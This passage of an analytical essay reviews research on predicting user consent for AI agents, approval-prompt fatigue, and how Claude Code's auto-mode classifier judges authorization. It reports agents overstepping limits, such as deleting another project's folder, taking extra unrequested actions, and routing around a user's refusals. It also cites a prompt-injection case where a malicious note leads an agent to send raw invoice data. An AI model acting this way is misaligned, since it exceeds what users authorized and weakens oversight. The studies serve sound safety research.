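*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that decides each request separately. The researchers put a modified version of Android on the phones of 131 people, who used it for 32 days on average. Apps requested sensitive data about every six seconds, too often to ask about each request, so the phone picked roughly one a day and asked its owner whether they would have allowed it. Participants gave 4,224 answers, 60% of which were refusals.

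The classifier learned from these answers and from circumstances such as whether the requesting app was visible on the screen. After a new user had answered 12 questions, its median accuracy was 96.8%, compared with about 84% for asking on first use. This cut errors at least fourfold. The system was also designed to ask the user whenever the classifier was unsure.

Much of this success came from people who are easy to predict. Just over half of the participants allowed nearly everything or denied nearly everything, and asking on first use worked for them about 93% of the time. It worked only about 64% of the time for the rest, who cared most about circumstances. The classifier made 43% fewer errors for this second group, which implies an accuracy of about 80%.

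### Predicting what people will share with an agent

The phone classifier handled ten fixed types of request. An agent may need a passport scan for one task and a list of favourite films for the next, and some tasks may need kinds of data that nobody anticipated. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict permissions for this wider range of requests.

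In one study, 205 people in the United States were asked to imagine training a personal assistant. Each participant read vignettes in which the assistant had a task, such as retrieving a tax filing, and a tool requested data to complete it. For each item of data, the participant chose among "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" and "never share". A quarter of the 20 permission questions included data that the task didn't need, and participants were warned that the assistant might collect too much.

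Many participants still shared too much. When they wrongly believed the task needed an item, they shared it about 78% of the time. A model that predicted their answers perfectly would reproduce these mistakes. Approvals that people give without reading the request would be even worse training data.

Wu and colleagues combined two methods of predicting what a user would allow. The first, in-context learning, puts examples in a language model's prompt instead of retraining the model. They gave OpenAI's o3-mini the user's past decisions and a description of the user, including age, education, use of AI and attitude to privacy. The second, collaborative filtering, is common in film recommendation systems. It finds people who made similar choices in the past and uses their other choices to predict the user's. The combined system adds the filter's most confident predictions to the language model's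 prompt.

| Information and threshold | Accuracy | Share of requests decided |
|---|---|---|
| No past decisions | 66.9% | 100% |
| Decisions from 1 to 4 past queries | 77.7% | 100% |
| Decisions from 4 to 16 past queries | 85.1% | 100% |
| Same history, confident predictions only | 94.4% | 25.9% |

Each query is a whole task, so it may include several decisions about data. The first few queries raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, and further history added less. Combining the language model with collaborative filtering made little difference, since they reached 84.4% and 83.3% on their own.

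The combined system's precision was 92.8%, so about seven of every 100 items it would have shared were ones the participant had said never to share.

The 94.4% figure needs the most care because it covers only about a quarter of the requests. Out of 1,000 requests, the system would decide 259, get about 15 wrong and leave the other 741 to the user. The selection of requests also favours the system. Wu and colleagues trained and tested it only on "always share" and "never share" answers, which made up fewer than half of the total, and left out every case in which the participant wanted the assistant to ask again.

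The 66.9% accuracy of the model without history is also slightly lower than that of a program that shared everything. Such a program would have been right 69% of the time, because 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the data were permissions. It would have protected no one, whereas the model withheld most of what people wanted withheld. But the model's accuracy is a poor reason to let an agent start guessing for a new user.

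Accuracy also varied with the person and the type of data. The system got every decision right for about 13% of users but averaged 70% for the least predictable fifth. It was always right about fitness goals but only 59% accurate on payment details, where most of its errors were withholding data that people would have shared. Withholding too much is safer than sharing too much, but a shopping agent that can't predict when it may use a card will have to ask about most purchases.

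Larger models don't seem to remove the need for data on a person's past decisions. In *PrivacySIM*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) had nine language models predict the answers of 1,000 people from five studies, including 200 of Wu and colleagues' participants. They gave the models each person's experience with AI and general attitudes to privacy, but none of their past decisions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4% of the time, about four percentage points better than with no information about the person. Most questions had four or five possible answers, so this score isn't comparable with the 66.9% above. Replacing a small version of GPT-5.4 with the full one raised accuracy by little more than a point.

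Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions*, condensed each person's past answers into a short written profile and used it to predict that person's privacy decisions. Accuracy reached 87% on one dataset, and across datasets it was 6 to 17 points higher than that of a model that knew nothing about the person. A user could also read the profile and correct any sentence that is wrong.

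### When stated preferences help, and when they mislead

Past decisions take time to accumulate, so a new user might prefer to describe what she wants. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* with 307 smartphone users in the United Kingdom and the United States. Each user wrote a short privacy statement and then decided whether various apps should have access to things like the camera, contacts or location. Together they made 14,682 decisions.

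GPT-4o agreed with individual users 66.5% of the time without the statements and 70.4% of the time with them. A model from Mistral improved even less, from 67.4% to 69.9%.

The averages are small, but the effect varied widely between people. Agreement rose by 55 points for the user who gained most and fell by 33 points for the one who lost most. Groschupp and colleagues looked at the ten users with the largest gains and the ten with the largest losses. Those who gained had written strong statements and followed them, for example by saying that they granted every permission and then doing so. Those who lost had often written one thing and done another, or had written a balanced statement that was little help to the model. Twenty users are too few to establish the pattern, but it makes sense, because a statement helps if it describes how someone decides, and many people don't know how they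 decide.

Participants then reviewed some of GPT-4o's decisions and the reasons it gave. In 611 cases, the model's decision had differed from the user's. On reflection, users agreed with the model in 48.6% of these cases, disagreed in 42.1% and were unsure in the rest. They were much more willing to accept a stricter decision than a looser one, agreeing with the model 59.8% of the time when it had denied access they had allowed, compared with 27.3% when it had allowed access they had denied.

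Some users probably changed their minds because they had made a mistake. Others may only have been persuaded by what they read, and Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish the two. They still count these changes of mind in the model's favour when they estimate that it decides correctly in 79% to 99% of cases, depending on the type of task. That estimate is too high as a measure of consent, because a user who is persuaded later had not agreed beforehand. An agent that overrides a refusal because the user may later change her mind has ignored her decision. Withholding something she would have allowed is less serious, since the agent can still ask her.

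People's choices also vary without persuasion. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people what they would want an agent to do, then had them supervise one through a simulated day. Even among those who approved or denied every action themselves, the outcomes matched their earlier preferences only about 75% of the time. Even a perfect record of what Nina wanted last week may therefore fail to predict some of her decisions today.

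### A rule for asking or acting

How accurate a prediction has to be depends on what happens if it is wrong. Let p be the chance of error, L the loss that an error would cause and c the cost of interrupting the user. Acting on the prediction has an expected loss of p × L. Asking costs c and, if the user answers correctly, prevents the loss. The agent should therefore act without asking only if

p × L < c

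Suppose the accuracy is 94.4%, so p is 0.056, and an interruption costs the equivalent of 50 cents of Nina's time and patience.

| Loss if wrong | Expected loss from acting | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.056 × $50 = $2.80 | $0.50 | Ask |
| $5 | 0.056 × $5 = $0.28 | $0.50 | Act |

The two choices cost the same when the loss is about $8.90. The agent would need accuracy above 99% to act alone when $50 is at stake, and none of these systems achieved that across all users and requests.

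Wu and colleagues' system reached 94.4% accuracy only on the quarter of requests about which it was confident. Its overall accuracy was 85.1%. At that rate, the expected loss when an error would cost $5 is about 75 cents, so the agent should ask even for errors that small.

Wrongly sharing data and wrongly withholding it have different consequences. Wijesekera and colleagues point out that a user can grant access later if the system wrongly denies it, but nobody can take back data once an app has it. In Wu and colleagues' full results, predictions to share were wrong about 7% of the time, while the published error rates imply that predictions to withhold were wrong about 28% of the time. If sharing wrongly costs $5 and withholding wrongly costs $1, the expected loss is 36 cents for sharing and 28 cents for withholding. Both are below the assumed 50-cent cost of asking the user, so an agent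 could act on either prediction. If sharing wrongly costs $50, the expected loss from sharing rises to about $3.60, so the agent should ask before sharing but could still withhold without asking.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) works through a larger example of the same idea, in which an agent gives guests access to a smart lock. The agent does best by asking only where the instructions are unclear, such as which email addresses belong to invited guests. Its expected score is then about 21, compared with about −18 if it asks at every step. These scores depend on penalties that the example assumes, so they illustrate the reasoning but are not evidence about real users.

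The hardest number to obtain is p. The agent needs the chance of error for each specific request, not an average, because the same system can be nearly perfect on fitness goals and poor on payment details. A model's own confidence may not be a reliable guide to that chance. Groschupp and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to be more confident when more users agreed with its decision, but they found no such relationship for the newer GPT-4.1.

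The user's answer can be wrong too. If she answers wrongly with probability q, asking costs c + q × L, and the agent should act when

(p − q) × L < c

Suppose Nina is tired and gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. With p at 5.6%, the difference is only 0.6 percentage points, so even a $50 loss adds 30 cents to the expected cost of guessing. Under the rule, the agent should now go ahead without her. The arithmetic is right, but it treats her mistake and the agent's as equivalent, even though a purchase she approves and later regrets was still her own decision.

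### A correct prediction that nobody agreed to

Under this rule, the agent never asks when p is zero, whatever the stakes. The philosophical objection to predicted consent is clearest in this case, since it holds that even a correct prediction is not consent if nobody consented. Singh calls granting consent a social action by which one party empowers another, and a program that predicts this action has not performed it for the user.

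Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, sets out the general argument that a normative power such as consent has its usual effect only when someone exercises it. Nina's hypothetical agreement is therefore not consent, just as a runner who would have won the race under other conditions has not earned the medal.

Another objection is that hypothetical consent may be redundant. An unconscious emergency patient would presumably agree to a transfusion because she wants to go on living and cares about people and projects, but these already seem to be good reasons to treat her. Her hypothetical consent would then only be evidence that those reasons exist. Similarly, if Nina would let an agent tell a restaurant about her nut allergy, the obvious reason to do so is the allergy.

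Enoch thinks hypothetical consent can sometimes do more than this. He distinguishes two things people want from autonomy. Nonalienation means that what happens to a person fits her deepest commitments, and sovereignty means that she has the final say. Hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation but not sovereignty. Suppose Nina is a vegetarian on principle and her agent orders her lunch while she is on a plane. By choosing a meal without meat, the agent respects a deep commitment of hers, even though she didn't choose the dish. But it is still up to her whether the agent may spend her money on lunch at all.

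This defence gives agents limited room to act without asking. Most of their requests, such as to give a courier a phone number, don't involve anyone's deepest commitments, so the only question left is who decides. When such commitments are involved, the stakes are usually high enough that the agent should ask anyway.

The objection is especially clear with collaborative filtering, which may predict that Nina will share her travel plans because people with similar histories shared theirs. Those people have no authority over Nina's plans, so it would be strange if their choices could give an agent permission to disclose them.

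How far the objection succeeds depends partly on what consent is. It succeeds completely on the communicative account, because Nina has communicated nothing. On the mental-state account, an accurate model may have detected real consent if she has already decided that restaurants may have her number. But she can't have decided about a request she has never considered, and prediction would be most useful for those requests. On Keiser's pluralist view, an agent that guesses correctly doesn't act against Nina's will, and a small enough risk of guessing wrong might be justified. That risk seems hard to justify, though, when she could answer a question in two seconds.

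The objection seems right but incomplete. A prediction is evidence about what someone would say, and improving that evidence doesn't mean they have said it. The replies to the objection are most useful as accounts of what else an agent needs before it may act on a prediction.

### Permission to predict

The best reply is that Nina can consent to having her choices predicted. She might tell her agent to judge from her past choices which travel companies may have her contact details. She has then actually consented, and the model only works out how her consent applies to a particular company.

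Norval and Henderson (2019) asked 67 people in the United Kingdom whether particular items from their Facebook accounts could go to audiences such as researchers or clinicians. They predicted the answers with reasonable accuracy in *Automating dynamic consent decisions for the processing of social media data*, a study of consent in medical research. They also ask when anyone should make such predictions, distinguishing predicting with a person's prior permission from predicting without it, and automating a decision from suggesting one for the person to confirm.

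The wording of a standing permission determines who bears the risk of error. If Nina says "share whatever I would agree to", an agent that guesses wrong has acted without her permission. If she says "share whatever you think I would agree to", her consent covers the wrong guess too. This is like asking a friend to order for you in a restaurant, where the friend hasn't wronged you if you dislike the dish. Agents probably need the second version, since they can't guarantee that every guess is correct. It is fair to the user only if she knows roughly how often the system is wrong and which decisions it will make. A blanket agreement to let software predict her wishes, buried in the terms of service, would be a return to notice and choice.

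An agent should not rely on predictions of what a user would allow when an action would cross a hard limit. Ordinary software should enforce those limits, while the agent can learn looser preferences about when to interrupt from experience. *Hedwig* (2026), a coding agent that learns from a developer's responses when to check in, is designed around this distinction. If Nina has said never to share her medical records, the agent should never infer from her later behaviour that she has changed her mind.

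It is uncertain how many people would give such a permission. Yan asked 35 participants to set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for only 10. Wu and colleagues' participants chose "always share" about a third of the time, but each choice covered a single item of data for a described task. The difference suggests that people find narrow permissions easier to give than broad ones. Neither study offered the option "predict my answer", so this reply has not yet been tested directly.

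### Undoing a wrong guess

A wrong guess does little harm if the user can easily reverse it, but being able to reverse an action isn't the same as consenting to it. An agent might add a dinner to Nina's calendar and let her delete it with one tap. This reduces L, which is a good reason to be relaxed about calendar entries. But if Nina doesn't delete the dinner, she may have accepted it or may not have seen it.

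Noticing matters a great deal. Suppose a wrong order costs $50, but Nina can cancel it within an hour with $1 worth of effort. If she notices nine mistakes in ten, the average loss per mistake falls to

0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $50 = $5.90

At an error rate of 5.6%, the expected loss is 33 cents, and the agent may act. If the user notices only half of the mistakes, the expected loss rises to $1.43, and the agent should ask. She will notice most of them only if the agent notifies her, and notifications, like questions, take attention. If each notification costs her 20 cents, the total comes to 53 cents, slightly more than a question would cost.

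Reversing an action also doesn't help once information has been disclosed, and most of these systems predict whether a user would allow a disclosure. Users at least need a way to cancel permissions that continue over time. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveys 21 papers and open-source systems and finds that few let users edit or revoke permissions they have already granted, although most of the five commercial agents it examines do.

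### Asking when unsure

Nearly all of these researchers recommend that the system pass uncertain cases to the user. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025) requires any agent that decides about privacy to recognize when past decisions don't settle a request, and then to ask. This fully answers the objection in the cases the agent sends to the user, because she makes the decision herself.

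Asking when unsure doesn't help with the cases the agent is sure about. If the agent is confident that Nina would share her address, but she has never let it decide such things, it still lacks her permission. Asking when unsure therefore works best together with a standing permission to act on confident predictions.

Predicting what a user would allow may only modestly reduce the number of questions an agent asks. At the threshold that gave 94.4% accuracy, Wu and colleagues' system would leave about three in four requests to the user. Groschupp and colleagues could automate 64% of decisions without allowing anything the user had denied, but in 30% of those automated decisions, the model denied something the user had allowed. An agent set up that way would protect its user's data but fail at many of the tasks she gave it.

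An agent should also sometimes ask even when it is confident of the answer. It may be almost certain that a pregnant user would tell her sister about the pregnancy. But she may still want to choose whether and when to do it, and an agent that told her sister without asking would take that choice from her, even if it had predicted correctly.

### When a prediction reaches the next agent

Delegation adds a risk that these studies, which all involve one system and one user, do not address. Suppose Nina's assistant predicts that she would allow a purchase and tells a shopping agent that the purchase is "approved". The shopping agent can't tell whether Nina said yes or a model guessed that she would. If it passes the approval on, later agents may treat the guess as something she said. An agent handing over a task should therefore label predicted consent as predicted and name any standing permission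 that lets it rely on the prediction.

Errors can also accumulate if several agents make their own guesses. If two agents each predict correctly 94.4% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.944² ≈ 0.109

If any wrong guess costs $5, the expected loss is 54 cents, just over the 50-cent cost of asking. The agents should therefore ask about a purchase that a single agent could reasonably have made without asking. They can avoid the extra question by letting only one of them predict what Nina would allow, preferably the assistant that has her history and a way to reach her.

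## What people do when an agent asks for approval

An agent that is unsure what its user would allow can show her an approval prompt, which asks her to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. Her answer should be better than any prediction because the decision is hers, but only if she has actually made a decision. The calculation above assumed that a tired user answers wrongly 5% of the time, but in a recent experiment people approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands.

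### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran in either case.

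The testers refused 143 of these commands. Anthropic's classifier, a model that reviews actions in the user's place, blocked 937. Testers had approved 800 of the commands it blocked and refused 6 of the commands it allowed. The other cells of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
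| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only slightly more than the 89.0% the classifier stopped alone. If their mistakes were unrelated, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. They refused 6, so those commands were probably harder for people to catch too.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could selection, since the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic doesn't separate the two effects.

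These results lower the expected benefit of asking. In the earlier $50 example, asking a user who always answered correctly saved an expected $2.80. If she catches only 13.6% of mistakes, asking saves an expected 38 cents, less than the assumed 50-cent cost of interrupting her. The agent still has no permission to act without asking, but the prompt gives her very little protection.

These results call for caution, partly because Anthropic tested its own product and published the results when it made the classifier the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't damage anything of their own. People might read more carefully when their own work is at risk, or less carefully when nobody is evaluating them. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier stopped in this experiment, which matters because a check that blocked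 everything would have scored 100%. Willison (2026), in the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant confirmation doesn't keep people safe. He points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the bad commands, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

A more basic limit is that the experiment measured only whether people notice danger, not whether they consented to what the agent did. A developer may want to delete an old database even though the command is dangerous, and a safe command may do something she never agreed to.

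### How much evidence a click provides

A click on "allow" is evidence of consent only if people click it more often for actions they want than for actions they don't. Dividing one approval rate by the other gives a simple measure, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio:

ratio = share of wanted actions approved / share of unwanted actions approved

A ratio of 1 means that the click is no evidence. The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, so their ratio was at most 1 / 0.864 ≈ 1.16, which is the value if they approved every harmless one. At that ratio, if a user wants 90% of the actions her agent asks about, clicking "allow" raises the chance that she wants a given action from 90% to at most 91.2%. A refusal is much stronger evidence that she doesn't want the action, as long as people rarely refuse things they want.

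Bolinger argues that communicating a yes creates a permission only if the receiver's best evidence doesn't undermine it. A company whose own experiment shows people approving dangerous commands has good reason to doubt a click approving one late in a long session.

### What developers do at work

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts are probably for routine commands that a careful reader would approve too, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The company's evidence about settings is more informative because it shows how many users have stopped answering some prompts altogether.

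An allow-rule is a standing instruction to run certain commands without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one for shell commands, which control the computer directly. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules that are nearly as broad, such as allowing every Python command, since a Python program can do almost anything. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule, so between about a quarter and a half of users had effectively allowed everything. At some point, 62% had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

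A broad rule is a real authorization, but it may cover much more than the user had in mind. A developer who is tired of approving the same test script may allow all Python commands, which also authorizes a script that the agent writes next week. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of 290 incident reports. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of those 105 and uninformative prompts in 31, with some overlap. One prompt asked only to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the file contains.

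Developers' own accounts suggest more care than the experiment found. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most (76.6%) said they check more closely when the risk is higher, as with requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. One interviewee, who faced a prompt every ten seconds, said that it defeated the point of using an agent.

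Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as evidence of a stable preference, because users may be approving out of fatigue or to meet a deadline. A model trained on such approvals could predict the next click perfectly and still learn very little about what the user wants.

Refusals can be ambiguous too. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on another way. He couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits he had tried to set. "No" might mean that the agent may not open this password file, or that it may not use the password at all. If the prompt has only a single "deny" button, the user can't specify which.

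### Where to ask and what to show

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan explains the purpose of the work before the agent starts, when changing course is easy, whereas a request to run a single command comes in the middle of the work and often takes expertise to read. The gap suggests that people do exercise judgement when they are able to evaluate a request.

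Developers may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, since a plan is partly a draft. Plans may also be wrong more often than commands are. The difference therefore doesn't show that developers are 13 times as good at spotting danger in plans. To test that fairly, Anthropic would have to insert a dangerous step into a plan, as it did with prompts, but it reports no such test.

Current products often ask for approval when people have the least information to decide. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that the most informative displays accompany plans and file edits, while the most common prompt shows a raw command on a single line. According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), many agents run a whole task and let the user inspect only the final result. Salerno and colleagues report that the 48 participants in that study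 preferred to confirm intermediate steps. Checking at the end can catch mistakes, but by then the user can't consent to actions the agent has already taken.

Even when the plan a user approves is fine, a later step may not be. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. Because the recipient and the tool are both permitted, the user can see the problem only if the approval prompt reminds her of the restriction and shows where the file came from.

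In the study, 80 unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt. The table gives the ratio defined above, counting legitimate requests as wanted actions.

| What the prompt showed | Legitimate requests approved | Unsafe requests approved | Ratio | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 91.7% | 55.0% | 1.7 | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 90.0% | 43.3% | 2.1 | 23.4 s |
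| Details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 87.5% | 32.5% | 2.7 | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around their combined consequence | 85.8% | 24.2% | 3.6 | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organizing that information around the consequence cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this benefit is less certain because the 95% interval runs from a cut of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also took twice as long as with the shortest prompt. At 100 requests a day, that would be 55 minutes of reading instead of 27, so detailed prompts make sense only for a small number of important actions. Each volunteer made only 12 decisions, so they had little time to get tired.

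Some approvals that look like mistakes may be real consent. In Yan's simulated day, 7 of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on every action approved 40% of these extras. Those who had set their own standing rules approved 67% of the extras they were prompted about, even though they saw fewer prompts overall, so fatigue is unlikely to explain the higher rate. People who decided on every action were also selective, as 30 of 34 allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 of 34 allowed a public post saying they were travelling.

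Each prompt described the action in plain language, so many participants may have approved the call because they liked the idea. A user can extend the task by clearly agreeing to something she didn't originally request. Yan's results are therefore better evidence that agents can easily get extra permissions than that people approve without thinking. Participants also reported feeling in control under all three designs, including the one that blocked the fewest extra actions, so feeling in control is a poor test of whether a design protects users.

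### Reusing an earlier yes

If people can read only a few prompts carefully, an agent shouldn't ask twice about the same thing, but deciding what counts as the same thing is difficult. Many systems offer "Always Allow" for a whole tool, so a user who chooses it to let an agent search a sales folder may also be letting the agent search everything else on her computer.

Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built ConLeash, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and compares each action with what the user has already allowed. It describes an action in four parts:

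φ = ⟨input, output, sensitivity, effects⟩

Each action or permission has four parts: where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the action does, such as read, write or delete. The possible values of these parts run from narrow to broad. For example, a single file is narrower than its folder, which is narrower than the whole computer, and reading alone is narrower than reading and writing. A new action φ falls within an earlier permission φ′, written φ ⊑ φ′, only if each part of φ is as narrow as the matching part of φ′ or narrower.

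Li and colleagues call this structure a risk lattice, in which some actions can't be ranked against each other. For example, neither permission to read the whole computer nor permission to edit one file includes the other.

Suppose the user has allowed the agent to read non-sensitive files in the sales folder.

| Next action | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read another price list in the folder | Nothing | Goes ahead |
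| Search the user's whole home folder | Broader input | Asks |
| Edit a price list | Adds writing | Asks |
| Email a price list to a customer | New destination | Asks |

ConLeash's approval prompts offer permissions of different breadths, such as for one file or the whole folder, and the user's choice becomes a rule for later actions. If several rules cover an action, the most specific ones apply, and if those conflict, ConLeash prompts the user again. Users can also set prohibitions that no permission overrides. A language model sorts each action into the four categories, and ordinary software then compares it with the rules, so a sorting error can still lead to a wrong result.

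This is close to attenuation, except that each action must fit within an earlier consent, rather than each agent's scope within the previous agent's. But the four parts leave out purpose and time, so permission to read the sales folder to answer a customer would also cover reading it for any other reason, today or next month.

Tests of ConLeash also illustrate that an action can exceed a user's consent without looking dangerous. Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers and found 291 actions that went beyond what the developer had previously allowed. ConLeash flagged 278 of them. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifier, which wasn't designed for this task, flagged 6. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another, and the classifier treated this as an ordinary file operation. The comparison favours ConLeash because Li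 and colleagues used its definition of a boundary, and some developers might not have minded the extra actions.

#### What 16 people can show

Li and colleagues also tried ConLeash with 16 people recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn. Each participant supervised three recorded tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary prompts for whole tools. The researchers varied the order and assignment of tasks. Participants then set their own prohibitions in three more tasks with a live agent.

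ConLeash allowed 41.9% of the agent's actions automatically because earlier consent covered them. Participants chose "Always Allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts, and 15 of the 16 chose it more often with ConLeash. This is probably because a lasting permission is easier to give when it has limits. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. When the researchers described a case in which the classifier would approve an action and ConLeash would ask, all 16 said they would trust ConLeash.

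The direction of these results is fairly convincing. If people were equally likely to use "Always Allow" more with either interface, a split of at least 15 to 1 in favour of ConLeash would occur in about one in 3,900 studies. The size of the preference is much less certain. With 15 out of 16, the 95% interval for the share of similar people who would prefer ConLeash runs from about 70% to nearly 100%. That interval assumes a random sample, but more than half of the participants used AI agents daily. One of the researchers also moderated every session by video call, which may have made participants more polite about the new system.

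Even with a larger sample, an hour would be too short to show whether people keep reading the requests after weeks of use. The 41.9% measures only how many questions ConLeash avoided, and Li and colleagues don't report how often participants refused the excessive actions it did ask about. ConLeash can bring an unusual request to the user's attention, but the user may still approve it, as Anthropic's testers did with most of the dangerous commands they could have refused.

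### When a language model collects the consent

In the studies above, an agent asks permission for its own actions. A language model can also collect consent on behalf of someone else, who then relies on the record. This is similar to delegation, and the best evidence on what the public thinks of collecting consent this way comes from surgery.

In *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025) asked 376 people in the United Kingdom to read about Robin, a patient who needs their gallbladder removed. Everyone read the same conversation about the risks and alternatives, and then read that Robin signed a form. Participants learned that Robin had spoken to either the treating surgeon, a junior doctor or a fictional AI app called Consent-GPT. They then rated whether the consent was meaningful, sufficient and proper.

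| Who collected the consent | Agreed it was valid | Satisfied with the process |
|---|---|---|
| Treating surgeon | 97.6% | 96.8% |
| Junior doctor | 96.2% | 93.1% |
| Consent-GPT | 87.6% | 59.5% |

Most people accepted the consent as valid, but many would have been unhappy to give it that way. Some comments suggest that they wanted a person who could notice confusion or worry. The study doesn't fully isolate the AI's effect, because Robin had ten minutes with a doctor on the morning of the operation but two weeks' access to the app. The extra time should have raised the app's ratings, so it probably doesn't explain why they were lower.

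People's judgments depended more on what the patient was told than on who explained it. On a scale from 0 to 100, median agreement that Robin could justifiably sue over a complication was 20 if Consent-GPT had mentioned the risk and 81 if it hadn't. The figures for the surgeon were 10 and 75. People were slightly more willing to blame the hospital when it used the app, but they expected the same disclosure from the app and the surgeon.

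The result applies only to a fairly safe arrangement, in which the surgeon checked the signed form before operating. Allen and colleagues also assume that clinicians remain responsible for judging whether the patient has capacity and is choosing voluntarily. The participants were between 19 and 60, although many surgical patients are older. Public acceptance doesn't make consent valid, since lay ideas of validity can differ from legal and ethical standards.

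Smaller studies in which people used a model had broadly similar results. In *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Surgical Consent* (Teasdale, Mills and Costello, 2024), 86 laypeople and medical staff discussed a tonsillectomy with ChatGPT. A systematic review, *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI*, reports that 71% of them felt informed enough to decide, but only 57% felt respected and would recommend the process. The review also describes a randomized trial of patients about to have a heart examination. Those who could question an earlier GPT model understood the risks better than those who spoke only to a physician, and the two groups were about equally satisfied. Permission prompts rarely let users ask questions before they click.

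## How deployed coding agents judge what the user authorized

With an approval prompt, the user approves or rejects an action just before the agent would take it. Auto mode, a setting Anthropic launched in Claude Code in March 2026, instead infers consent from the instructions she has already given, possibly over several hours. Before the agent acts, a classifier reads the session and decides whether she has authorized the action. Auto mode is probably the best-documented case of software inferring consent from a live session.

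This classifier is supposed to find something the user has already said, unlike software that predicts consent. A correct approval therefore rests on a real act of consent, as the communicative account requires. But the user's words rarely describe the exact command the agent is about to run, so the classifier has to judge whether they cover it.

### Actions that need no check

According to Anthropic's documentation, each action goes through these steps until one of them settles it:

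1. **The user's own rules.** If she has written a rule that allows or forbids a command, or makes the agent ask first, that rule usually decides.
2. **Reading and editing in the project.** The agent may read files and edit those in its working folder without review, with a few protected exceptions.
3. **The classifier.** It reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and the start of any subagent.

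Auto mode sets aside the user's broadest allow-rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because otherwise the classifier would never receive the commands that can do the most damage. Narrow rules, such as one for a single test script, stay in force. Setting aside the broad rules overrides permissions that users gave, which seems justified for rules this broad.

Edits in the project skip the classifier because developers can review and reverse them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of files. This exemption is based on the risk of harm, not on the user's consent, so an agent that rewrites a file nobody asked it to touch has still overstepped, even if the developer can quickly restore the file.

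### What the classifier reads

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, such as the commands it proposes. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary, since it might persuade the classifier that the user had implicitly approved something. Anthropic also removes the results of the agent's actions, because a file or web page may contain instructions that don't come from the user.

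When Anthropic added the commentary and results to the input, the classifier became worse at catching overreach. A version that received only the actions, without the user's messages, missed the fewest overreaching actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The classifier now also receives the project's standing instructions. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, it also receives a report on whether there is any.

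Removing the results means that if the user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job 4172, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that number in a list of her jobs or made it up.

### Unauthorized until the user says otherwise

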